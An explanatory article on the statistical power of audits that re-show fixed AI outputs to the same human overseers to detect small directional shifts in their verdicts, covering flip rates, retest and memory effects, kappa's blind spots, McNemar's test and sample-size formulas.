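# Statistical power for detecting small directional shifts in overseers' verdicts

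## Testing whether human judges of AI have changed

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. It matters for AI oversight because developers rely on people to judge what AI systems produce, and those people may slowly start judging differently. A developer or an outside auditor can check for this by asking the same people to judge the same outputs again some months later. Some answers will differ even if nobody's standards have changed, because people are not perfectly consistent. The test's power to detect a small, consistent shift despite this variation depends on how many outputs, people and repetitions it includes.

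An overseer is a person whose judgments developers use to train, approve or correct an AI system. An overseer who takes part in an audit is a rater.

### Why overseers' standards might move

Present-day oversight "bottoms out in human judgement", according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Its examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and filtering the text a model first trains on. If overseers' standards shift, the shift can pass into the model. If the people who later approve the model share that shift, comparing the model with current human verdicts would not reveal it.

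Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, raised an early form of the worry in two short posts from December 2018, both listed in the forum index *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai suspected that human values have the same weakness. Even an AI system built to help might put people in situations too new for their moral thinking, or give them persuasive but wrong moral arguments that they had asked for. Dai also thought that deliberately manipulating people's values would be easier than defending against such manipulation, because an attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has no clear way to tell manipulation from useful information. One reply is that people can reason their way out of a misleading first reaction, though reasoning and intuition can also err in the same direction.

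In *Universality and security amplification*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined many copies of himself working together. If one copy occasionally fails by chance, the others can make up for it. But if a clever argument corrupts one copy, showing it to ten copies corrupts all ten. Raters are less alike than copies of one person, but the distinction still applies to them. An auditor who adds raters averages out chance variation but not an influence the raters share.

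Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026) that human judgments enter every stage of alignment training, auditing and oversight, yet their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If they are right, a small loosening of reviewers' standards could let through more bad outputs than its size suggests.

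Their paper also discusses scalable oversight, a family of proposals for improving human supervision of hard tasks, for example by breaking a task into parts that are easier to check. Many of these proposals give the judge help from an AI, which may well improve individual verdicts but also means overseers spend more of their working day reading AI-written analysis.

*The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, describes a different route to the same outcome. In its example, a radiologist who has seen a hundred scans flagged by an accurate system gradually shifts from evaluating the image to confirming the system's output. The article is about declining skill and attention rather than changing values, but either would appear in a record of verdicts as more approvals. There is little direct evidence that overseers drift. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific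 judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, cite earlier studies in which exposure to AI-generated material changed people's standards and beliefs, and their own study comes close to a direct test.

### The fixed-case audit

The simplest test keeps the material constant and watches the people.

1. The auditor picks the cases. A case is one AI output with its context. The set should cover the kinds of output that overseers meet in their work, and it needs borderline examples, because a small change in standards may leave clear-cut verdicts untouched.
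2. The auditor freezes the set. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a protocol for this, although it applies the protocol to AI annotators. It recommends 100 items for most uses, deliberately includes items on which human coders might disagree, and forbids any later modification.
3. Each rater judges each case as acceptable or unacceptable. One such judgment is a verdict, and one occasion on which the raters go through the cases is a round. The earlier verdicts with which the auditor compares later ones form the baseline.
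4. After an interval, the same raters judge the same cases again, under the same instructions. Ideally they do not know which cases are repeats.
5. The auditor compares each verdict with the same rater's earlier verdict on the same case. A verdict that differs is a flip, and the share of verdicts that flip is the flip rate.

The cases need shuffling in every round, because an auditor who always put the same ones last could mistake tiredness for a view about those cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies crowd workers who each labelled 200 images in one sitting. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images, and then their accuracy fell sharply. This worker was picked as an extreme example, so the pattern may not be common.

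Keeping the same raters matters just as much. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks human reviewers' scores of an AI agent over several months. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). After adjustment for who was reviewing, the rise was 0.102 a month, so changes in the roster of reviewers had hidden nearly all of the trend. One reviewer's overall impression score also fell while the more detailed index rose. Because the agent itself was changing, it is impossible to tell from its scores alone how much of that fall came from the reviewer. Having reviewers score unchanged cases over time would remove this ambiguity.

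Routine monitoring with fresh material does not remove this problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people label about 300 new items a week and engineers check an AI judge against those labels. If the people all became more lenient together, the AI judge would appear to have become stricter. The new labels also join the training and validation data, so later versions of the judge might become more lenient too.

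The calculations use a hypothetical audit of 200 cases, divided into 10 case types of 20 cases each. A case type is a group of cases that have a similar subject or call for similar judgment, such as medical advice or political persuasion. The same 20 raters judge every case four times a year. Each round yields 4,000 verdicts, so a comparison of two rounds uses 4,000 pairs of verdicts, each pair from the same rater on the same case.

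### Flips, net shifts and disagreement

The net shift, in percentage points, is the number of flips towards acceptable minus the number towards unacceptable, as a share of all repeated verdicts. Drift is a net shift that builds up in one direction over rounds.

The three tables below show why the auditor needs to know the direction of the flips as well as their number. Each table has four raters and four cases, with A for acceptable, U for unacceptable, and an arrow for a flip. All three start from the same baseline, in which half of the 16 verdicts are "acceptable" and the raters split three to one on every case. Each table then has four flips, a flip rate of 25%.

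In the first table the flips cancel:

| Rater | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Acceptable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U → A | A | A → U | U | 2 → 2 |
| 2 | A | U | U | A | 2 → 2 |
| 3 | A → U | A | U → A | U | 2 → 2 |
| 4 | A | A | U | U | 2 → 2 |

Two verdicts flipped in each direction, so the net shift is zero. The raters still split three to one on each case, although the dissenter changed in two of them. Chance alone often produces this pattern.

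Now all four flips go towards acceptable:

| Rater | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Acceptable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U → A | A | A | U | 2 → 3 |
| 2 | A | U | U → A | A | 2 → 3 |
| 3 | A | A | U → A | U | 2 → 3 |
| 4 | A | A | U | U → A | 2 → 3 |

The net shift is 4 out of 16, or 25 percentage points. No single rater has changed much, so the auditor can see the shift only by adding the raters' results together.

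In the last table the raters move apart:

| Rater | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Acceptable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | A | A | U → A | 2 → 3 |
| 2 | A → U | U | U | A | 2 → 1 |
| 3 | A | A | U → A | U | 2 → 3 |
| 4 | A | A → U | U | U | 2 → 1 |

Raters 1 and 3 have become more lenient and raters 2 and 4 stricter, so they now split two against two on every case. But the flip rate and the net shift are the same as in the first table, so a test of the net shift would not detect the change. An auditor who cares about growing disagreement has to measure it separately.

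### Are 12 flips against 8 a sign of drift?

Suppose that an auditor has 100 repeated verdicts and finds 20 flips, 12 towards acceptable and 8 towards unacceptable. The net shift is 4 percentage points. (A flip rate of 20% keeps the arithmetic easy; measured rates vary.)

If the raters' standards haven't changed, each flipped verdict was as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time, so this result is quite ordinary under that assumption.

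The standard error measures this chance variation as the typical distance between the net shift an audit finds and the one it would find with unlimited similar verdicts. With 20 flips among 100 verdicts, the standard error is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 flips, which equals 4.5 percentage points. The measured shift of 4 points is less than one standard error from zero. The 95% range for the true net shift extends roughly two standard errors either side of the measured shift, from about −5 to +13 points.

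The auditor also needs to decide in advance what counts as a signal. One possible rule is that at least 15 of the 20 flips must go the same way. If there is no drift, the flips behave like fair coin tosses and meet this rule about 4% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Requiring only 14 flips would raise that rate to about 12%. By convention, many researchers accept a two-sided rate of 5%, meaning that it counts false alarms in both directions.

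Because the 15-flip rule is strict, it can miss real shifts. If the raters have shifted by 4 points, so that on average 12 flips in 20 go towards acceptable, the rule would detect the change in only about 13% of audits, which is its power against a shift of that size. A split of 12 flips to 8 is therefore not good evidence that the raters have shifted, and it does little to rule out a shift.

The minimum detectable shift is the smallest net shift that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80% at a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%. In this example it is about 12 points, which corresponds to an average split of 16 flips to 4. It is roughly 2.8 standard errors, with about 2 needed to reach the threshold for a signal and another 0.8 needed for four audits in five to exceed it.

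More verdicts shrink the standard error relative to the shift. The same proportions in the example audit would mean 480 flips in one direction and 320 in the other. The difference of 160 flips, with a standard error of about 28, would be more than five standard errors from zero. However, that calculation wrongly treats the 800 flips as independent. Several raters may change their minds about the same awkward case, and a news event or redesigned interface may move everybody for one round, a temporary influence known as a round shock. This is a milder form of Christiano's problem of the ten copies, and it makes the true standard error larger than the simple one. Even a clear net shift between two rounds does not establish drift, since it may vanish in the third.

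### What the test cannot tell

The test can detect a shift, but it cannot by itself show what caused it. Raters who understand the subject better than before, raters following a revised guideline and raters worn down by persuasive AI outputs could all produce the second table above.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* can show that one worker improved over the first images of a session and declined in its second half, because each image has a known right answer. But many oversight cases have no agreed answer to check against. A reader commenting on Dai's question, *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, adds that the same change can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. To interpret a shift in these cases, an auditor needs other evidence, such as the raters' stated reasons or a record of changes to their instructions.

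### Published audits and their power

We know of no published audit of human overseers of AI that states its statistical power, though one may exist. The closest study is by Zhang and colleagues, who asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. They used the first wave of ratings to tune the system that chose the ideas for the second. Each researcher also rated one unchanged human-written idea in both waves, without knowing that it would return.

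Ratings of the unchanged idea rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero. The average change stayed positive under different ways of handling outliers, but its statistical significance depended on the method. The title's claim that judgment "drifts" is therefore stronger than this result supports. The study does show that individual researchers were inconsistent. By the paper's calculation, one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently considered a real change.

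The main text gives no power calculation, but the published range implies a standard error of about 0.28 points and a minimum detectable shift of about 0.8. A study of this size would miss a true shift of half a point more often than not. The same uncertainty affects the paper's other main finding, that the gains from tuning disappeared after correction for drift. The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave. After subtracting the change in each researcher's score for the unchanged idea, the difference was −0.16, with a range from −0.77 to 0.45. That range includes both no gain and a gain as large as the uncorrected one.

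Audits of AI judges report their own error rates more fully. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had an AI judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items that humans had already labeled. The method detected a silent change of model version in all 60 runs. Li also tested the common alternative of repeating an ordinary significance test whenever a new score arrives, which raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The human labels in this design are all collected before monitoring begins, so it cannot detect a later change in the people who supplied them.

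## How much verdicts vary when nothing has changed

In the example of 12 flips against 8, one verdict in five changed on repetition, and chance flips were equally likely in either direction. Real raters may flip more often than the auditor expects, which makes a shift of a given size harder to detect. They may also flip more often in one direction than the other for reasons unrelated to their standards, and the auditor may then report drift where there is none.

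### A model of one verdict

Suppose that the auditor records each verdict as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. A simple statistical model treats that number as a sum:

*verdict = average + case + rater + rater-with-case + round + rater-with-round + case-with-round + residual*

Everything before the residual adds up to the chance that this rater approves this case in this round. The residual is the rater's verdict, counted as 100% for "acceptable" and 0% for "unacceptable", minus that chance. If the chance is 40%, the residual is +60 points for an "acceptable" verdict and −40 for an "unacceptable" one. Over many repetitions, the residuals average out to zero.

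The table shows one invented verdict on an AI's answer to a medical question, given in a round some months after the baseline. Effects are in percentage points, and terms that involve the round are zero at the baseline.

| Term | Example | Effect | When the same rater repeats the same case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Raters approve 60% of all cases | 60 | Cancels |
| Case | This answer gives a drug dose without a warning | −20 | Cancels |
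| Rater | This rater is more lenient than most | +10 | Cancels |
| Rater-with-case | The rater used to be a nurse and is strict about doses | −10 | Cancels |
| Round | All raters have become slightly more lenient about everything | +3 | Remains |
| Rater-with-round | This rater is in a forgiving mood this week | +5 | Remains |
| Case-with-round | News of an overdose has made all raters wary of this answer | −12 | Remains |
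| Residual | The rater skims past an important sentence | Varies | Remains |

This rater had a 40% chance of approving the answer at baseline and a 36% chance in the later round. The chance fell even though raters in general became 3 points more lenient, so a single rater's view of a single case is a poor guide to the general trend. The two verdicts have a 47% chance of differing, almost entirely because of the residual.

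The drift the auditor is looking for shows up in the round term, and so does a round shock. The residual averages out as verdicts accumulate, but averaging out the rater-with-round term requires more raters, and averaging out the case-with-round term requires more cases.

Comparing each rater with themselves removes a lot of noise, because people often disagree with one another more than with their own earlier answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the two responses in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but ratings of the same pair by two different annotators were within one point of each other in only 78% to 84% of comparisons,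 depending on the kind of similarity.

The same pattern appears in an unrelated field, autism assessment. In *Assessing Autism Spectrum Disorder in People with Sensory Impairments*, two observers each rescored ten videos and exactly matched about 89% of their own earlier scores. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was about 0.9 between an observer's first and second scores but only 0.63 between observers.

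The sum is an approximation. The chance of approval cannot exceed 100%, so a general rise in leniency affects borderline cases more than cases that nearly everyone already approves, and the case term does not cancel completely. Models that allow for this are common. Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017), in *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, analysed moral judgments with a related model that had separate effects for each participant and each moral problem.

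### How chance produces flips

Let p be a rater's chance of approving a particular case. If p stays the same and the residuals in different rounds are independent, the probability of approving the case and then rejecting it is p × (1 − p), and so is the probability of rejecting it and then approving it. The direction of a chance flip can therefore be treated as the toss of a fair coin.

The flip rate for the case is the sum of these two probabilities, 2p(1 − p). It is 50% when p is 50%, 32% when p is 80%, and just under 10% when p is 95%. An overall flip rate of 20% can describe different groups of raters. They might have about an 89% chance of giving their usual verdict on each case, or they might always give the same verdict on 60% of the cases and have a 50% chance of giving either verdict on the other 40%.

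A third round helps separate chance flips from lasting changes of mind. A verdict that flips twice goes from acceptable to unacceptable and back, or the reverse. The combined probability of these two sequences is p(1 − p), half the probability of the first flip. So half of all chance flips should reverse in the next round, whatever the value of p. A rater who has changed their mind would flip back less often.

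### Measured flip rates

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI answers to a question of their own, one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had originally called one answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

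These percentages are imprecise. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% range for the overall figure would be about 57% to 77%, and the true range is wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a range of about −7 to +37 points, so the sample does not firmly establish that strong preferences are more stable, though that is plausible. The remaining 32% is not quite a flip rate, because participants could also answer "about the same" and some of the 24 changed answers may have been moves to that option.

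Because slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers used only the strong ones to develop and test their model. An auditor who dropped inconsistent cases would also get a lower flip rate, but would lose the borderline cases the audit needs.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), a larger study with a better measure of reversals, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" at the midpoint, and answered again 6 to 8 days later. On average, 14% of them crossed the midpoint, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. If participants had been required to choose between two verdicts, and half of those moves had become flips, the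 flip rate would have been close to 20%.

The crossings were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few careless ones. More than half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, but only about 5% did so on three or more. When 241 of them answered a third time, another 6% to 17% crossed it. Those who had crossed the first time had about five times the odds of crossing again as those who had not, which would be expected if many of the original changes were chance flips that then reversed. Participants who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only about a fifth of the crossings.

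Judgments of dilemmas about killing are an odd proxy for judgments of AI outputs, but they may not be unusually unstable. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, which is similar to the figures from other moral questionnaires.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI outputs. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored very similar exchanges with an AI. In 136 pairs, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

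The 44 pairs show how much a verdict can change when the output stays the same, but they can't be used to estimate a flip rate because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Based on their own reading of the content, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the pairs as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no real view on the question. If that classification is right, some cases are unsuitable for an audit because the verdicts don't reflect a standard that could drift.

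Most of these intervals are much shorter than the three months between rounds in the example audit. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) covers a longer period but only one reader, who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels. The reader did this three times for each myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappa between 0.47 and 0.73, but kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. The reader had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the low agreement. Self-consistency evidently depends heavily on what the rater has to decide, so a flip rate borrowed from a different task may be misleading.

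None of these studies measured how often overseers flip between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" after three months. A flip rate of 20% is a reasonable planning figure, but rates of 14% or 32% are also plausible. With 100 independent pairs of verdicts, the minimum detectable shift would be about 10 points at a 14% flip rate and about 16 points at 32%. The auditor could get a better figure by having their own raters judge the cases twice at the start, a week or two apart, before the raters' standards have had much time to change.

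### Noise that has a direction

Random flips between approval and rejection balance out on average only if each rater's probability of approving a case stays the same. Just taking part in an earlier round can change that probability, which researchers call a retest effect.

Cellini and colleagues found what looks like a directional shift. To test whether sleep changed moral decisions, they gave 60 students moral problems at 9 in the morning and again at 5 in the afternoon. Forty of the students napped in between, and 17 of those reached REM sleep. Whether or not they had slept, students rated sacrificing one person to save several as less acceptable in the afternoon. The published averages fall by 0.1 to 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 7, except in one type of dilemma for the REM group, where the average rises from 2.8 to 3.5. That rise is hard to reconcile with the finding that the groups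 did not differ, and it may be a misprint.

The students' yes-or-no choices are closer to the verdicts in an audit. Their choices about whether to sacrifice someone did not change detectably. But in everyday problems about lying, stealing and similar conduct, they chose to break a moral rule more often in the afternoon: about 48% of the time, up from 38%, averaged over the groups. They had become more permissive by this measure within eight hours, even though they had become stricter by the other.

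The study does not prove that repetition caused these changes. The two sessions used different but matched sets of problems, and every student did the later session in the afternoon, so time of day could be responsible. Cellini and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that students learned the common structure of the dilemmas and used their earlier decisions as a reference point, and that lying may have seemed less serious after a series of decisions about killing. Raters who have just judged a set of dangerous AI outputs might similarly become more lenient about mildly bad ones.

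A retest effect of 3 points in the example audit would produce about 120 more flips in one direction than in the other. That is more than four standard errors, so the simple test would almost certainly signal drift. This would correctly show that the raters' verdicts had moved, but it would mislead an auditor who took it to mean that overseers who had never seen the fixed cases had changed too.

One way to check is to keep a random subset of raters out of the baseline round, so that they first judge the cases in the later round. If the returning raters have shifted but the newcomers' verdicts resemble the baseline, repetition is the likelier cause. If the newcomers differ from the baseline by the same amount, a wider change is more likely. This check is less precise than the main test because comparing different people brings back the rater term. Another option is to discard the first round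 as practice, which helps if the effect comes from learning the task and soon wears off.

Inattention can also produce a net shift. Suppose raters approve 80% of cases at baseline. In the next round they are bored and guess on one case in ten, approving half of those. The approval rate falls to 77%. Nobody's standards have changed, yet the auditor sees a shift of 3 percentage points towards unacceptable. If raters had approved half of the cases at baseline, the guesses would have left the overall rate unchanged.

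The choice of cases matters for a similar reason. If the set contains only outputs that these same raters rejected at baseline, every flip has to be towards acceptable, even if nothing has changed. The auditor needs to select cases without using the baseline verdicts, or collect a fresh baseline after selecting them.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found a link between noise and direction in PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates nearly everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, an auditor who dismissed the least consistent raters after the baseline could make the group's average verdict stricter. Comparing only raters who took part in both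 rounds keeps their removal from affecting the measured shift.

### When raters remember their answers

Remembering earlier answers makes people look more consistent than they are. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two sets of answers so that participants would be less likely to recognise the dilemmas. Cellini and colleagues told students to expect an attention task in the afternoon, so they had no reason to rehearse their moral decisions. Qiu and colleagues repeated items within a single sitting, so memory may account for some of the consistency they found, even though they reversed the order of the responses.

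Suppose that raters would flip 20% of their verdicts if they judged each case afresh, but they remember 30% of their earlier verdicts and repeat them. The measured flip rate falls to 14%. A real shift of 4 points shows up as only 2.8 points, because the remembered verdicts cannot reflect any new standard. The standard error shrinks by only about 16%, so the test loses as much power as if the auditor had thrown away 30% of the verdicts. The smallest true shift it can reliably detect becomes about a fifth larger.

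A low flip rate is therefore not always a good sign, and it can lead an auditor to plan for too few verdicts. An auditor might run a pilot with a gap of one day, measure a flip rate of 14%, and choose the number of verdicts accordingly. If the rate after three months is 20%, the audit would need about 43% more verdicts than planned. Longer gaps and a larger set of cases make individual answers harder to remember, though raters who see the same cases every quarter may come to know them well.

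### Why agreement between raters can miss drift

Many annotation projects monitor quality by having several people judge the same items and measuring how much they agree. Two common measures are Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which both correct for agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

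In the invented example below, two raters judge the same 100 cases in two rounds:

| Round | Both say acceptable | Both say unacceptable | They disagree | Approval rate of each rater | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 0.58 |
| Later | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 0.58 |

Both raters have become more lenient by 20 points, yet they agree on 80 cases in each round. Chance agreement is 52% both times, so kappa stays at 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha does not change either.

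In the model, comparing two raters in the same round cancels every term they share, including the round term, where drift appears. Comparing one rater across two rounds keeps the round term and cancels the stable differences between raters. Raters can therefore agree with each other without being consistent over time, and vice versa.

Kappa can also fall when disagreement has not increased. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked an AI's annotations and agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their overall kappa was only 0.067. Nearly all the annotations were correct, so chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. If the two raters in the table later each approved 80% of the cases and still agreed on 80 of them, their kappa would drop to about 0.38. An auditor might wrongly conclude that they were disagreeing more.

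Discussion among raters can improve their agreement while shifting their standards. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded a set of AI responses, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and coded the same set again. Such a workshop is a sensible way to train raters, but it could also move them all together towards whichever interpretation the group settles on. That study had answers from three experts to compare with both rounds, but many oversight cases have no such reference.

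This weakness of agreement measures is well known in research that relies on human observers. Kazdin (1977), in *Artifact, bias, and complexity of assessment*, warned that agreement between observers can be trusted only after researchers remove sources of bias that can distort it. Comparing two observers does reveal drift when only one of them has drifted. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, a second observer coded ten randomly chosen videos, and the comparison showed that the observer who coded brushing movements had drifted. If both observers had drifted in the same way, their codes would still have matched.

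Measures of consistency over time can also miss a directional shift if they depend only on the order of the scores. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports correlations between repeated ratings, and a correlation stays the same if everyone's rating rises by one point. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people twice assessed how much each section of 50 research articles contributed. Their rankings of the sections barely changed, but a uniform rise in scores would not have changed the rankings either. The paper cautions that an AI annotator can be highly consistent and still be systematically biased.

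*Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* uses agreement between coders to test whether different people apply the coding manual in the same way. To check separately for drift, the coders scored 30 videos and then scored them again two weeks later. The study summarises both checks with kappa, which counts a flip in either direction as a disagreement, so the second check does not reveal the net shift.

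## Comparing two audit rounds on the same cases

Kappa ignores the direction of flips, so an auditor looking for drift needs a different calculation. *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) gave formulas for testing the difference between two percentages from the same people or items. The test built on them is now the standard way to compare paired yes-or-no answers.

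### McNemar's test

Suppose that raters repeat 1,000 verdicts with these results:

| | Later: acceptable | Later: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: acceptable | 510 | 90 | 600 |
| Baseline: unacceptable | 110 | 290 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The approval rate rose from 60% to 62%. The 510 verdicts that stayed acceptable add the same amount to both rates, and the 290 that stayed unacceptable add nothing to either, so the difference comes entirely from the verdicts that flipped. Of the 1,000 cases, 110 changed from unacceptable to acceptable and 90 changed the other way, for a net gain of 20 approvals.

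If standards have not changed, the flips behave like fair coin tosses, and the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of their number. McNemar's test divides one by the other:

*z = (flips towards acceptable − flips towards unacceptable) / √(all flips)*

Here z is 20/√200, or 1.41. By chance alone, z falls beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so 1.41 would not count as a signal. If another 5,000 verdicts had stayed acceptable in both rounds, z would still be 1.41.

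The auditor can add up flips from very different cases, because chance flips are equally likely in both directions whatever a case's flip rate.

With few flips, the result depends on which version of the test the auditor uses. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real change. The exact version, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, had an average false-alarm rate of 2%, well below the intended 5%, which reduces its power. The z version's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, never exceeded 5% and had almost as much power as the z version.

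The choice of version can decide whether a result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In one of their medical examples, 16 of 161 patients gained a complete response to treatment and 6 lost one. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if gains and losses were equally likely, was 0.053 by the exact version, 0.035 by mid-p and 0.033 by z. An auditor should pick the version before seeing the verdicts. With the 800 or so flips expected in the example audit, the versions give nearly the same answer.

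### How many repeated verdicts are enough?

Each repeated verdict scores +1 if it flips towards acceptable, −1 if it flips towards unacceptable and 0 if it stays the same. The average score is the net shift, d. The average squared score is the flip rate, f, because a flip in either direction has a squared score of 1. The variance of a single score is therefore f − d², or f when there is no net shift.

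With n independent repeated verdicts, adding the 1.96 standard errors needed for a signal to the 0.84 needed for 80% power gives the minimum detectable shift:

*d = 1.96 √(f/n) + 0.84 √((f − d²)/n)*

Solving for n gives the number of repeated verdicts the auditor needs:

*n = (1.96 √f + 0.84 √(f − d²))² / d²*

Both f and d are fractions, so 5 points is 0.05. The statistician R. J. Connor published the formula in 1987, and a sample-size calculator from Zarathu includes code for it. The table gives approximate results for three plausible flip rates.

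| Net shift to detect | 14% flip rate | 20% flip rate | 32% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,000 | 15,700 | 25,100 |
| 2 points | 2,700 | 3,900 | 6,300 |
| 3 points | 1,200 | 1,700 | 2,800 |
| 5 points | 440 | 630 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 110 | 155 | 250 |

When the shift d is small, the formula reduces to about 7.85 × f/d². Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed, while doubling the flip rate only doubles it. The 4,000 pairs in the example audit would be just enough to detect a 2-point shift at a 20% flip rate if they were independent, but verdicts from the same rater or on the same case are not.

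*Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* compares several other approximations, which differ mainly in how they treat the variance when there is a real shift. Documentation from the software company SAS describes Miettinen's as slightly more accurate than Connor's but liable to underestimate the sample size. For shifts of a few points, the differences between the approximations are much smaller than the uncertainty about the flip rate.

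Solving the short formula for the shift gives a minimum detectable shift of 2.8√(f/n). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to a comparison of two ways of choosing video frames for an AI to examine. On 200 questions, one method alone was right 18 times and the other alone 17 times. With these 35 disagreements, the minimum detectable difference was 8.3 percentage points, so the nearly even split does not show that the methods were equally good.

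Power falls gradually below the minimum detectable shift. With 630 verdicts and a 20% flip rate, the test detects a 5-point shift 80% of the time, a 3.5-point shift half of the time and a 2-point shift 20% of the time. An auditor who finds a barely significant shift and repeats the audit at the same size has only about an even chance of finding it again, even if the measured shift is exactly right. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two language models that differed by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions, with a p-value of 0.049. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would have required about twice as many questions.

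It can help to plan around the number of verdicts that flip between rounds instead of the total number of verdicts. At a 20% flip rate, a 5-point shift means that 12.5% of verdicts flip one way and 7.5% the other, a split of about 63 to 37, and the auditor needs about 125 flips to detect it. At a 32% flip rate, the same shift produces a split of only 58 to 42, which takes about 320 flips to detect. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, plans its tests in a similar way, by counting disagreements within pairs. It needs about 30 disagreements to detect a 75-to-25 split, and a bank of 50 pairs would supply that many only if 60% of the pairs disagreed. It raised one of its tests from 30 pairs to 50 because of the power calculation, and still describes that test as a detector of strong asymmetries.

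An auditor who has guessed the flip rate wrongly can correct the plan partway through. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) studies this for clinical trials, where researchers count the disagreements so far and recalculate the sample size without looking at which treatment the disagreements favour. An auditor could likewise count flips after the first few hundred repeated verdicts, without looking at their direction, and then add cases if necessary. Unlike adding cases because the result looks promising, this does not create extra false alarms, since the number of chance flips does not affect which way they go.

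### What repeating the cases saves

An auditor could instead draw fresh cases for every round and compare the approval rates. If raters approve 60% of cases, a single verdict has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the difference between two unrelated verdicts has twice that, 0.48. The difference between repeated verdicts with a 20% flip rate has a variance of 0.20. Fresh cases would therefore need 2.4 times as many verdicts in each round, about 1,500 instead of 630 to detect a 5-point shift and 9,400 instead of 3,900 to detect a 2-point shift. This assumes one verdict per fresh case. If many raters judge each case, an unusually good or bad draw of cases affects all their verdicts together, and fresh cases need even more extra verdicts.

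Repeating the same cases saves more verdicts when the raters are more consistent. At a 32% flip rate, fresh cases would need only 1.5 times as many verdicts as repeated ones. At 48%, a baseline verdict would not help predict the later one, so repeating the cases would save no verdicts.

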